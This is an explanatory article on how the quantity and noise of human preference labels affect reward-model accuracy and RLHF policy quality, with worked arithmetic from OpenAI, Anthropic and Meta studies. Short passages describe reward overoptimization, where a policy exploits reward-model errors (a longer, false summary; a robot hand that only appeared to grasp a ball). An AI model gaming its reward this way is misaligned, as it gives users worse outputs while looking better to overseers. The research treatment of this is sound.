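# How reward-model accuracy and policy quality depend on the quantity and noise of preference data

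## How preference labels train a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any single response, then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on video games and simulated robots, with people comparing clips a second or two long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it on summaries written by a language model. Developers now combine RLHF with instruction tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose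 answers a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They use preference labels for what those methods don't cover, mostly style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule.

Preference labels cost money, and some of them are wrong. A developer with a fixed budget can buy more labels, or can buy fewer but more accurate labels by hiring experts or asking several people about each pair. The value of each option depends on how labels affect the reward model and how the reward model then affects the policy.

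### From one comparison to a score

Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips. He has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival, and they are cycling to the beach. Two of their models summarised it. Summary A has the first date, the cycling and the nerves. Summary B leaves those out but has the detail that he met the girl a few days ago. Suppose an annotator prefers A. The post, the two summaries and that choice make one comparison. (The summaries are real; the choice and all the scores below are hypothetical.)

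A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It takes in the post with one summary at a time, so it never has A and B side by side. Say it gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For a score difference of 1, this probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A score difference of 1 corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

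The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same 73%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A raw score therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores can't be compared across different posts.

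Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. The quantity it minimises is the pairwise logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If A is scored 1 higher than B, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, when the annotator picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, when the annotator picks B. The slope of the loss, rather than its size, determines how far each label moves the scores. The slope has a magnitude of 0.27 for a label for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label for B, which narrows it. A label that contradicts the current ordering therefore changes the gap almost three times as much as a label that agrees with it.

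A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction changes the gap between the two responses' rewards more than a label that agrees with it. If the gap is 1 in favor of A, and 73 of 100 annotators choose A while 27 choose B, the effects cancel (73 × 0.27 is about 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. Given enough data, the reward model therefore settles on the gap that reproduces the proportion of choices. In practice, it has to estimate that proportion from single labels on many similar Reddit posts, which is one reason the number of comparisons matters. The same asymmetry makes the loss large when an easy pair is labeled wrongly: at a gap of 3, a correct label gives a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one gives 3.05.

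### From the score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N summaries of the beach post, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the KL divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions, to measure how far this moves the output from the original policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. It is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so it grows slowly, while the computation required grows in proportion to N.

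Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy assigns to summary y of post x, π_start is the same probability before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own output, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. They use it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

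The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting policy's odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). Suppose the gap is 1 and the starting policy was equally likely to write either summary. With β = 1, the trained policy favours A by 2.7 to 1, which is the same 73% as before. With β = 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1. If the two summaries are really equally good, the gap is a mistake of the same size in both cases, but with the weaker penalty (β = 0.1) the policy almost never writes B.

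*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the Bradley-Terry model is not a necessary choice, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-N, which picks the response with the top score and so uses only the order. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, unless the developer retunes β to compensate.

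Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best possible policy and solved it for the reward. The score of a response comes out as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in any pair. What remains can go straight into the logistic loss:

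loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π_start(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_start(B)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same function that gave 0.73 above. At the start of training the policy has not moved, the implied gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. To reach an implied gap of 1 with β = 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of A over B by the same factor of 22,000.

DPO still contains a reward model, defined by the policy's own probabilities, and one can test how well it orders pairs. But basic DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating and scoring new ones. In DPO, a wrong label also affects the policy directly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list one advantage of the two-stage method as letting developers evaluate the reward model on its own before any policy depends on it.

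### Pairwise accuracy and policy quality

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons held out of training in which the labelled winner gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The maximum is usually below 100% because the human labels in the test set are noisy too. If every held-out pair had a 73-to-27 split like the one above, the highest possible accuracy would be 73%, even for a reward model with exactly the right scores.

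Researchers measure policy quality in several ways, and the resulting numbers can't be converted into one another. Stiennon and colleagues measure human preference as the share of the policy's summaries that people prefer to the reference summaries written by the original posters. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers one policy's response to another's. Simulated experiments use the score from a "gold" reward model, described below.

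A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still produce a poor policy. Suppose a summary C is twice as long as A and says the couple go swimming, although the post rules swimming out. If longer summaries mostly won in the training data, the reward model might give C a score of 3, and best-of-16 would then return C whenever it was among the 16 samples. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this error, because the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and contain nothing like C. Gao and colleagues also use answer length to make this point. Training a policy is a search for the outputs that score highest, and a reward model's mistakes are concentrated among those outputs. Researchers use the term overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true quality typically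 improves at first and then often declines.

A reward model can also misorder many pairs of nearly equal summaries, which lowers its accuracy but does little harm to a policy that follows it, because either summary would have been acceptable. For reasons like these, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour separately. Calibration means that when the model gives one summary a 73% probability of being preferred, that summary is preferred about 73% of the time.

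### Three things called noise

Papers on preference data use the word "noise" for at least three things, which do different damage and call for different remedies.

Some wrong labels are slips, where the annotator meant A but clicked B, or was tired and skimmed. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, define an error as a failure to follow the instructions, and the annotators they interviewed mostly blamed fatigue and shortcuts. Slips happen even on easy pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for. At a gap of 6, it predicts 99.8% agreement. Christiano and colleagues accounted for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers pick the better option, so this assumption implies 5% wrong labels and caps predicted agreement at 95%.

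In a near-tie with a gap of 0.1, the formula gives A a 52.5% chance of being preferred, so an annotator who picks B has not made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for such labels, and with enough labels it estimates the small gap correctly. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated teachers instead of people, has separate settings for how random choices become on close pairs and for flipping a label after the choice is made. *PLC-DPO* (2026) makes the same distinction during training by treating flipped labels and ties as different hidden states.

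Annotators also disagree because their tastes or values differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from existing datasets. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators compared a 356-word response with a 53-word one. For a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, they compared a response that rejected the idea with one that listed some methods. People who disagree about these examples would probably disagree again if they labeled them a second time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes this kind of disagreement as signal rather than noise.

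A standard reward model cannot distinguish a near-tie from a difference in values. If labels split 75 to 25 in favour of response A over response B, the fitted reward gap is 1.1 whether everybody leans mildly towards A or three quarters of people firmly want A and one quarter firmly want B. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that one person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They worry about similar-looking labels from people who have no preference but answer because the task demands it, or whose choices depend on the wording or the order of presentation. Where annotators differ in ways that the data do not record, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals the voters place below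 it. This rule may be reasonable, but developers who use standard training adopt it without deciding to.

Harvey and colleagues recommend having the same annotator label a pair again later, which helps separate the causes of disagreement. A difference in values should persist after a month, while slips mostly won't recur and choices on near-ties will vary. A stable disagreement can also come from unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, which better instructions would fix. None of these checks is possible in a dataset with one label per pair, and measured agreement rates between annotators don't separate the causes.

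The noise rate, e, is the share of labels that disagree with a reference judgement, and it can vary greatly with the choice of reference. If the reference is the response with the truly higher score, pairs with a score gap of 1 have a noise rate of 27% even when annotators make no mistakes. Flipping 27% of labels at random changes the data quite differently, because it affects easy pairs as often as hard ones.

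### Gold reward models in place of people

Measuring how policy quality responds to more or cleaner labels requires training many reward models and policies and having people judge all of them. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017, using a game's own score in place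 of a human judge.

Studies differ in how they turn the gold model's scores into labels. Gao and colleagues always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner, so if the gold scores are 1.4 for summary A and 0.4 for summary B, A wins every time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) draws each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, so A would win 73% of the time. Fixed labels have no slips and no randomness in near-ties, but they also hide the size of each gap, which is why Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies' scores afterwards. A thousand fixed labels are probably more useful than a thousand from people. Researchers who want slips can flip a chosen share of the labels, so they know e exactly.

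A single gold model cannot represent differences in values, because it gives each response only one score. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the design also omits the gap between what people label and what they want. Their example is a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They add that the results might not carry over to people because reward models tend to resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models all share the GPT-3 architecture, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person would be.

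## Reward-model accuracy and the number of human comparisons

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published experiments that trained reward models on varying numbers of comparisons and measured their pairwise accuracy. The models are now old, but the experiments still matter because the labels came from people hired to judge responses rather than from a gold reward model. Accuracy generally rose with more data, and where the developers quantified the gain, it was roughly constant for each doubling of the dataset. Their results differed on whether more labels or a larger reward model helps more.

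### Summaries and web answers at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments on their Reddit summaries. They trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

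Three doublings of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes a little over six doublings, which by a similar estimate raised accuracy by about 11 points. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human, measured by how well one labeler predicts another's choice.

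Both rates are averages, and individual measurements vary around them. Stiennon and colleagues also report how often two finished reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labelers on three sets of summaries. The larger model is about 2.4 doublings bigger, so at 1.8 points per doubling it should lead by 4.3 points. It led by 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points, with standard errors of one to two points on each agreement rate. Results also varied with the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer, so the researchers tried between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on a development set. This variation matters because the effect of doubling the data is only 1.1 points.

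A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different task in *WebGPT* (2021). They had trained GPT-3 models to search the web and write answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Annotators compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Around 16,000 comparisons trained the final reward models, and the rest served for evaluation. The researchers varied both the share of the data they used and the size of the reward model (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters).

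On web answers, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points to reward-model accuracy, more than four times the gain of about 0.4 points from doubling the number of parameters, though the trend for parameters was noisier. On summaries, doubling the comparisons had added about 60% as much as doubling the parameters.

### Anthropic's formula for helpfulness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether a developer should pay for a larger dataset or for larger models. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which they asked a language model for help and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses. The main dataset had about 96,000 of these comparisons, plus about 44,000 from a separate task in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses. Anthropic trained seven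 reward models on this dataset, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last.

For the helpfulness comparisons alone, they found that this formula roughly fits the results:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model, and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would reach 72% accuracy, and accuracy falls as either number decreases.

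Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the usual convention in this literature, predicted accuracy rises by about 1.0 percentage point per doubling of the data and 0.5 per doubling of the model size. With base-10 logarithms, it rises by only 0.45 and 0.2. The choice hardly changes the predicted accuracy near the largest models and the full dataset. A 52-billion-parameter model with 80,000 comparisons has a predicted accuracy of 71.5% with natural logarithms and 71.8% with base 10. The choice matters more for small models. The predicted accuracy of the 13-million-parameter model is 5.8 points below that of the 52-billion one with natural logarithms, and 2.5 points below with base 10.

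The ranking of data and model size does not depend on the base. The coefficient for data is about twice the coefficient for parameters, so doubling the labels does as much as making the reward model 4.4 times larger. The same sum for the summaries gives a factor of 1.5, and for the web answers a factor of about 23. A developer who read only the 2020 paper would have put the next dollar into a larger model, and one who read either of the later two would have been more inclined to buy labels. (None of the three compares the actual prices of labels and computing time, which a real budget would need.)

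The sampling error is also large relative to these effects. Bai and colleagues held out 5% of their data for testing in their standard split, or about 4,800 helpfulness comparisons. At 72% accuracy, the standard error on that test set is about 0.65 points. Two reward models tested on the same pairs share much of that error, so the difference between their accuracies is more precise than either accuracy alone. Still, doubling the data adds only about one point, so a slope fitted across many models and dataset sizes is more reliable than any single pair of results.

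### Why data and model size change places

Anthropic's researchers also trained their reward models on the OpenAI summaries. The learning curves differed considerably from those for helpfulness. Accuracy changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and the researchers gave up on fitting a simple formula. They suggest that this may be related to the fact that the summaries came from a model with about 6 billion parameters.

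This is the closest the studies come to a controlled comparison, because the developer and the family of models stayed the same while the dataset changed. It suggests that model size mattered so much in Stiennon and colleagues' results partly because of the summaries themselves. Their seven models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which covers the whole jump. The average slope across a jump is steep even if size matters little on either side of it. If this reading is right, the 1.8 points per doubling would be a poor guide to what happens beyond 13 billion parameters.

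Bai and colleagues also trained Anthropic's reward models on a large set of comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on human labels, and D leaves those pairs out. If a developer adds 10,000 human labels to a large body of related comparisons and then adds 10,000 more, D doubles but the total amount of preference data barely grows. The return per doubling of D could therefore be lower than for a reward model with no earlier preference training. OpenAI's reward models for summaries instead started from a model already trained to summarise, and its reward models for web answers started from a model already trained to imitate people browsing.

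The developers also counted comparisons differently. Anthropic's workers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest rating. Nakano and colleagues kept ties and trained on them as if half the annotators had chosen each answer. Anthropic therefore needed more than 80,000 judgements to collect its 80,000 comparisons, which contain fewer close pairs than an unfiltered set would.

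Across the three studies, the accuracy gain per doubling of the data was largest for the smallest dataset (1.8 points, with at most 16,000 training comparisons) and smaller for the two larger ones (1.1 and 1.0). This is consistent with each doubling adding less accuracy than the one before, but the studies also differed in their tasks, models and annotators, so three results can't establish it.

### More than a million comparisons at Meta

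For its Llama 2-Chat models, released in 2023, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better the chosen one was. The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta brought in more annotators and they got faster.

As Meta collected more preference data each week, it fine-tuned reward models of several sizes on the growing total. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy generally rose with more data. Accuracy had not levelled off by the end, which Meta took as a sign that more annotation would improve it further. Meta did not give a formula for this trend or say how much accuracy rose each time the data doubled.

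The absence of a plateau is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a curve that gains a fixed amount with each doubling of the data never levels off, even though each gain takes twice as many new comparisons as the last. Meta's total grew by a factor of 255 over the 14 batches, or almost exactly eight doublings. The first seven batches supplied 5.7 of those doublings with about 280,000 comparisons, and the last seven supplied the other 2.3 with more than 1.1 million. At the rate for OpenAI's summaries, accuracy would have risen about 6 points between the first batch and the seventh, and about 2.6 points between the seventh and the last.

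Meta also broke down the accuracy of its final helpfulness reward model by how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All helpfulness test pairs | 63.2% |

The overall figure of 63.2% is well below the 72% in Anthropic's formula, although Meta had more than ten times as many comparisons. Much of the gap comes from the near-ties shown in the table, which lower the highest accuracy any reward model can reach. Meta kept them, whereas Anthropic had dropped its weakest-rated pairs. The same Meta reward model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, though it may have helped that Meta's training mix included similar public datasets.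 The model scored about 12 points higher on OpenAI's test set than on Meta's, which is about the gain from eleven doublings of data at 1.1 points each.

Meta argues that accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. If so, average accuracy understates how useful the reward model is.

### How a changing test set bends the curve

Developers who collect labels in batches usually sample the responses from their latest policy, so the kind of pairs being compared changes as the dataset grows. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses, and the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply.

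Some arithmetic on Meta's table shows how much this can matter. Suppose an early test set has equal shares of the four ratings. The reward model scores 66.0% on it. Suppose a later test set has 10% "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% "negligibly better" pairs. With its accuracy on each kind of pair unchanged, the reward model now scores 61.7%. It has lost 4.2 points without getting any worse. At 1.1 points per doubling, the developer would need about 14 times as many labels just to bring the measured accuracy back to where it was. (These shares are invented, and only the four accuracies are Meta's.)

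In real experiments, reward models have also been less accurate on pairs from stronger models. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three stages: first from an early model, then from best-of-N sampling, usually with 16 samples, and finally from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Their last reward model, trained on data from all three stages, scored 74%, 70% and 67% on the test pairs from the successive stages. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 70.8% of pairs from a small supervised model, 69.7% from a larger one, and 62.3% from a policy trained with human feedback. The labelers also agreed less with one another on that last set.

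A changing test set can distort the curve in either direction. If a developer tests each week's reward model on that week's new pairs, the growing difficulty of the pairs hides part of the benefit of more data and makes the curve look too flat. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and pooled them into its test sets. On a pooled set, a reward model trained on the first few batches has to judge responses from policies that did not exist when its labels were collected. Later batches add labels for responses from those newer policies, so the curve looks too steep because some of the improvement comes from more relevant labels, not just more of them. Meta warns that reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly on responses from a new policy, which is why it gathered fresh comparisons before each round of training.

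Wrong labels in the test set make measured accuracy rise more slowly than true accuracy. Suppose a random fifth of the test labels are wrong and a reward model learns to order a further 1% of pairs correctly. It gains on the four fifths with correct labels and loses on the other fifth, so measured accuracy rises by 0.6 points instead of 1. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only high-confidence labels, which they expected to match their own judgement 80% of the time on average. If they also used these labels to measure their gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data, the gain would have been smaller on unfiltered labels. This is another reason why small differences between the developers' slopes probably mean little.

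### What three more points would cost

All three of the fitted rates describe accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of the dataset size:

accuracy = a + b log D

Multiplying the dataset size D by a factor k adds b log k to the reward model's accuracy, whatever the initial value of D. Each additional point of accuracy therefore requires multiplying the dataset by the same factor. At 1.1 points per doubling, that factor is 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.88.

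Each extra point of accuracy requires multiplying the dataset by a constant factor, so each point takes more new comparisons than the last. Starting from the 64,000 comparisons that OpenAI had for summaries, the first extra point would take about 56,000 more, the second about 106,000 and the third about 198,000. Gaining all three would require about 424,000 comparisons in total, 6.6 times the original number.

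The same calculation for each study gives:

| Study | Points per doubling of labels | Points per doubling of model size | Factor for three more points | Comparisons, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.1 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 64,000 to 424,000 |
| Nakano and colleagues | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 16,000 to 51,000 |
| Bai and colleagues, natural logarithms | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 80,000 to 591,000 |

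Anthropic doesn't state the base of the logarithm in its formula, and the amount of data needed for a three-point gain depends on it. Dividing 0.03 by the coefficient of 0.015 gives 2, so the dataset has to grow by a factor of the base squared. That factor is 7.4 with natural logarithms. With base 10 it would be 100, or 8 million comparisons.

Even without that ambiguity, small errors in the slope cause large errors in the estimated amount of data needed, because the slope is in the exponent. If the true rate for summaries were 0.8 points per doubling instead of 1.1, three more points would take 13 times the data. At 1.4 points per doubling, they would take 4.4 times. Both rates seem plausible given the scatter between training runs, so the table provides little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

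A developer could instead try to gain the three points with a larger reward model. The summary results imply that a model 3.2 times larger would be enough. Anthropic's formula implies that it would have to be about 73 times larger, and the web-answer results imply about 180 times, both far beyond the sizes that the researchers tested.

The table also assumes that accuracy keeps rising by the same amount with each doubling of the data. OpenAI's summary experiment covered three doublings, and the extra three points would need another 2.7 doublings. The gains must eventually shrink, because noisy test labels limit how high accuracy can go. A reward model that predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler does may already be close to that limit.

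Later work has fitted other curves. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from public forums, and reports power laws for test loss instead of a line for accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used simulated labels from a gold reward model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The square root of the logarithm of that number fitted the gain in reward well. The study measured the reward of the selected responses, not pairwise accuracy, so its curve doesn't directly apply to accuracy. If accuracy did follow such a curve, each additional percentage point would require multiplying the number of comparisons by a larger factor than the one before, and the costs in the table would be too low.

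### What one pass over the data can show

Bai and colleagues estimated the effect of dataset size without training a separate reward model on each amount of data. They trained each reward model for a single epoch, meaning that it was trained on every comparison once, and kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fixed. A quarter of the way through 80,000 comparisons, such a model has been trained on only the first 20,000 human labels, so its accuracy at that point estimates what a dataset of 20,000 would give. Measuring accuracy throughout one training run therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against dataset size.

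The estimate is probably a little low, because a developer who had only 20,000 comparisons would normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which tends to improve the final model. Stiennon and colleagues and Meta both lowered the rate over the whole run. Under that kind of schedule, a model taken from halfway through is unfinished, so each dataset size needs its own run. Every point on a fixed-rate curve lacks the improvement from lowering the rate. If they all fall short by the same amount, the slope is still right, but that is an assumption.

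When a reward model trains for one epoch, more labels also mean more updates. OpenAI's reward models for summaries trained on batches of 64 comparisons, so one pass over 8,000 comparisons took 125 updates and one pass over 64,000 took 1,000. Some of the improvement could have come from the additional training rather than the additional information. One could test this by training on the smaller dataset for several epochs. Meta reports that training for more than one epoch can lead to overfitting, and Anthropic stopped at one to avoid the same problem. This makes it less likely that extra passes would have closed the gap, but it doesn't show how much a second pass over 8,000 comparisons would have helped.

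The points on a single learning curve are not independent, because they share one ordering of the data and one random start. An unlucky start can shift a whole stretch of the curve, so a smooth curve may make the results look more certain than they are. The labels are not independent either. A typical conversation in Anthropic's dataset contributed about four comparisons, all on the same subject and usually from the same worker, so the 80,000 comparisons in the formula correspond to about 20,000 conversations. Four labels from one conversation probably improve a reward model less than four from separate conversations, so a developer who collected single-turn comparisons might see a different accuracy gain per label.

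A learning curve can't show the effect of collecting new labels from a different source. If the training data is in random order, each part of the run resembles the rest, and the curve shows only how much worse the reward model would be with a random part of the same dataset. But a developer deciding whether to buy more labels will usually sample new responses from a newer policy. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the data's source by training one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their first stage and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second. Because D was the same for both reward models, the formula would have predicted the same accuracy for each.

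## Why more comparisons help some datasets and not others

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured how much extra comparisons helped using their own models and training recipes, so the differences between their slopes have many possible causes. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, narrowed these down by applying the same procedure to four public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public release of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. SafeRLHF, from Peking University, focuses on safety. LMSYS contains votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that shows two models' answers side by side. In UltraFeedback, language models supplied both the responses and the judgements.

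Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of each dataset. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose most with SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. That is roughly two to four times OpenAI's gain per doubling for summaries. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones.

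Shen and colleagues also measured what share of each dataset a reward model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. It needed 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF but at least half of SafeRLHF, which they take as a sign that SafeRLHF contains little redundant data. The absolute numbers are much closer, at 14,000 to 35,000 of HH-RLHF's 140,000 comparisons and at least 15,000 of SafeRLHF's 30,000 or so. They reply, reasonably, that LMSYS is about as small as SafeRLHF and still levels off sooner. The 95% threshold is also loose. A reward model that ends at 70% accuracy passes it at 66.5%, and random guessing is already 50% accurate, which is 71% of that final accuracy.

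### Match between the training data and the test

Those accuracies were measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a public benchmark with separate sections for chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Adding comparisons from the same source often left RewardBench accuracy unchanged and sometimes lowered it. At every dataset size, UltraFeedback was the best source for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. A reward model trained on 10,000 SafeRLHF comparisons beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on the safety questions, since HH-RLHF was still the better source for reasoning.

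*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* presents a simplified model that may help explain the difference. In it, only a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to each prompt, and the upper limit on the policy's gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, only through the product p × M. A dataset that is a tenth as relevant therefore needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same limit. If we apply the model loosely, HH-RLHF was less than a fourteenth as relevant to RewardBench's safety questions as SafeRLHF was.

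In that model extra comparisons are useless at worst, but in practice they can do harm. *WorldPM* includes results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained separately on three datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. On a test of harmlessness, accuracy was 72.7% with the smallest dataset, 69.7% with the middle one and 62.9% with the largest. The datasets differ in much more than size, so the drop can't be attributed to quantity alone. But a developer who picked the largest dataset would have scored almost ten points lower on this test than with the smallest. Annotators for the largest dataset may have favored answers that complied with a request, which would teach a reward model to mark down refusals.

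Topic similarity alone doesn't determine how well preference data matches a benchmark. *WorldPM* built 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums, using the votes on answers as labels, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. On RMB, a general benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the model reached 76.7% with data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, against 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. Data from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, so training only on mathematics questions made the model nearly as good at judging general conversation as training on the full range of StackExchange topics.

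They conclude that preferences transfer across subjects. It may also matter who votes and why.

StackExchange voters probably reward correct and clear answers, which is close to the standard used in these benchmarks, whereas Reddit voters may reward a joke. If so, the standard annotators use matters more than the subject matter.

A developer with a mixed pool of data can also give more weight to the comparisons that suit the intended use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) automates this weighting for reward models and reports that the method works on human preference data in various settings.

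### New prompts, repeated prompts and more users

A developer can collect more labels by writing new prompts or by sampling more responses to the old ones. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared the two methods on 11,000 mathematics questions. One series used every question and increased the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to each new problem.

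For the same total number of solutions, more questions always gave a better reward model than more solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose among 64 solutions. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, where interviewing five people in one household yields less information than interviewing one person in each of five households. If n labels come in groups of m, and labels in a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

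n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, so it is a rough guide to training a model. The table applies it to the two series with an invented correlation of 0.1.

| Labelled solutions | Independent labels, all 11,000 questions | Independent labels, 40 solutions per question |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 39,000 | 11,000 |
| 110,000 | 58,000 | 22,000 |
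| 220,000 | 76,000 | 45,000 |
| 440,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

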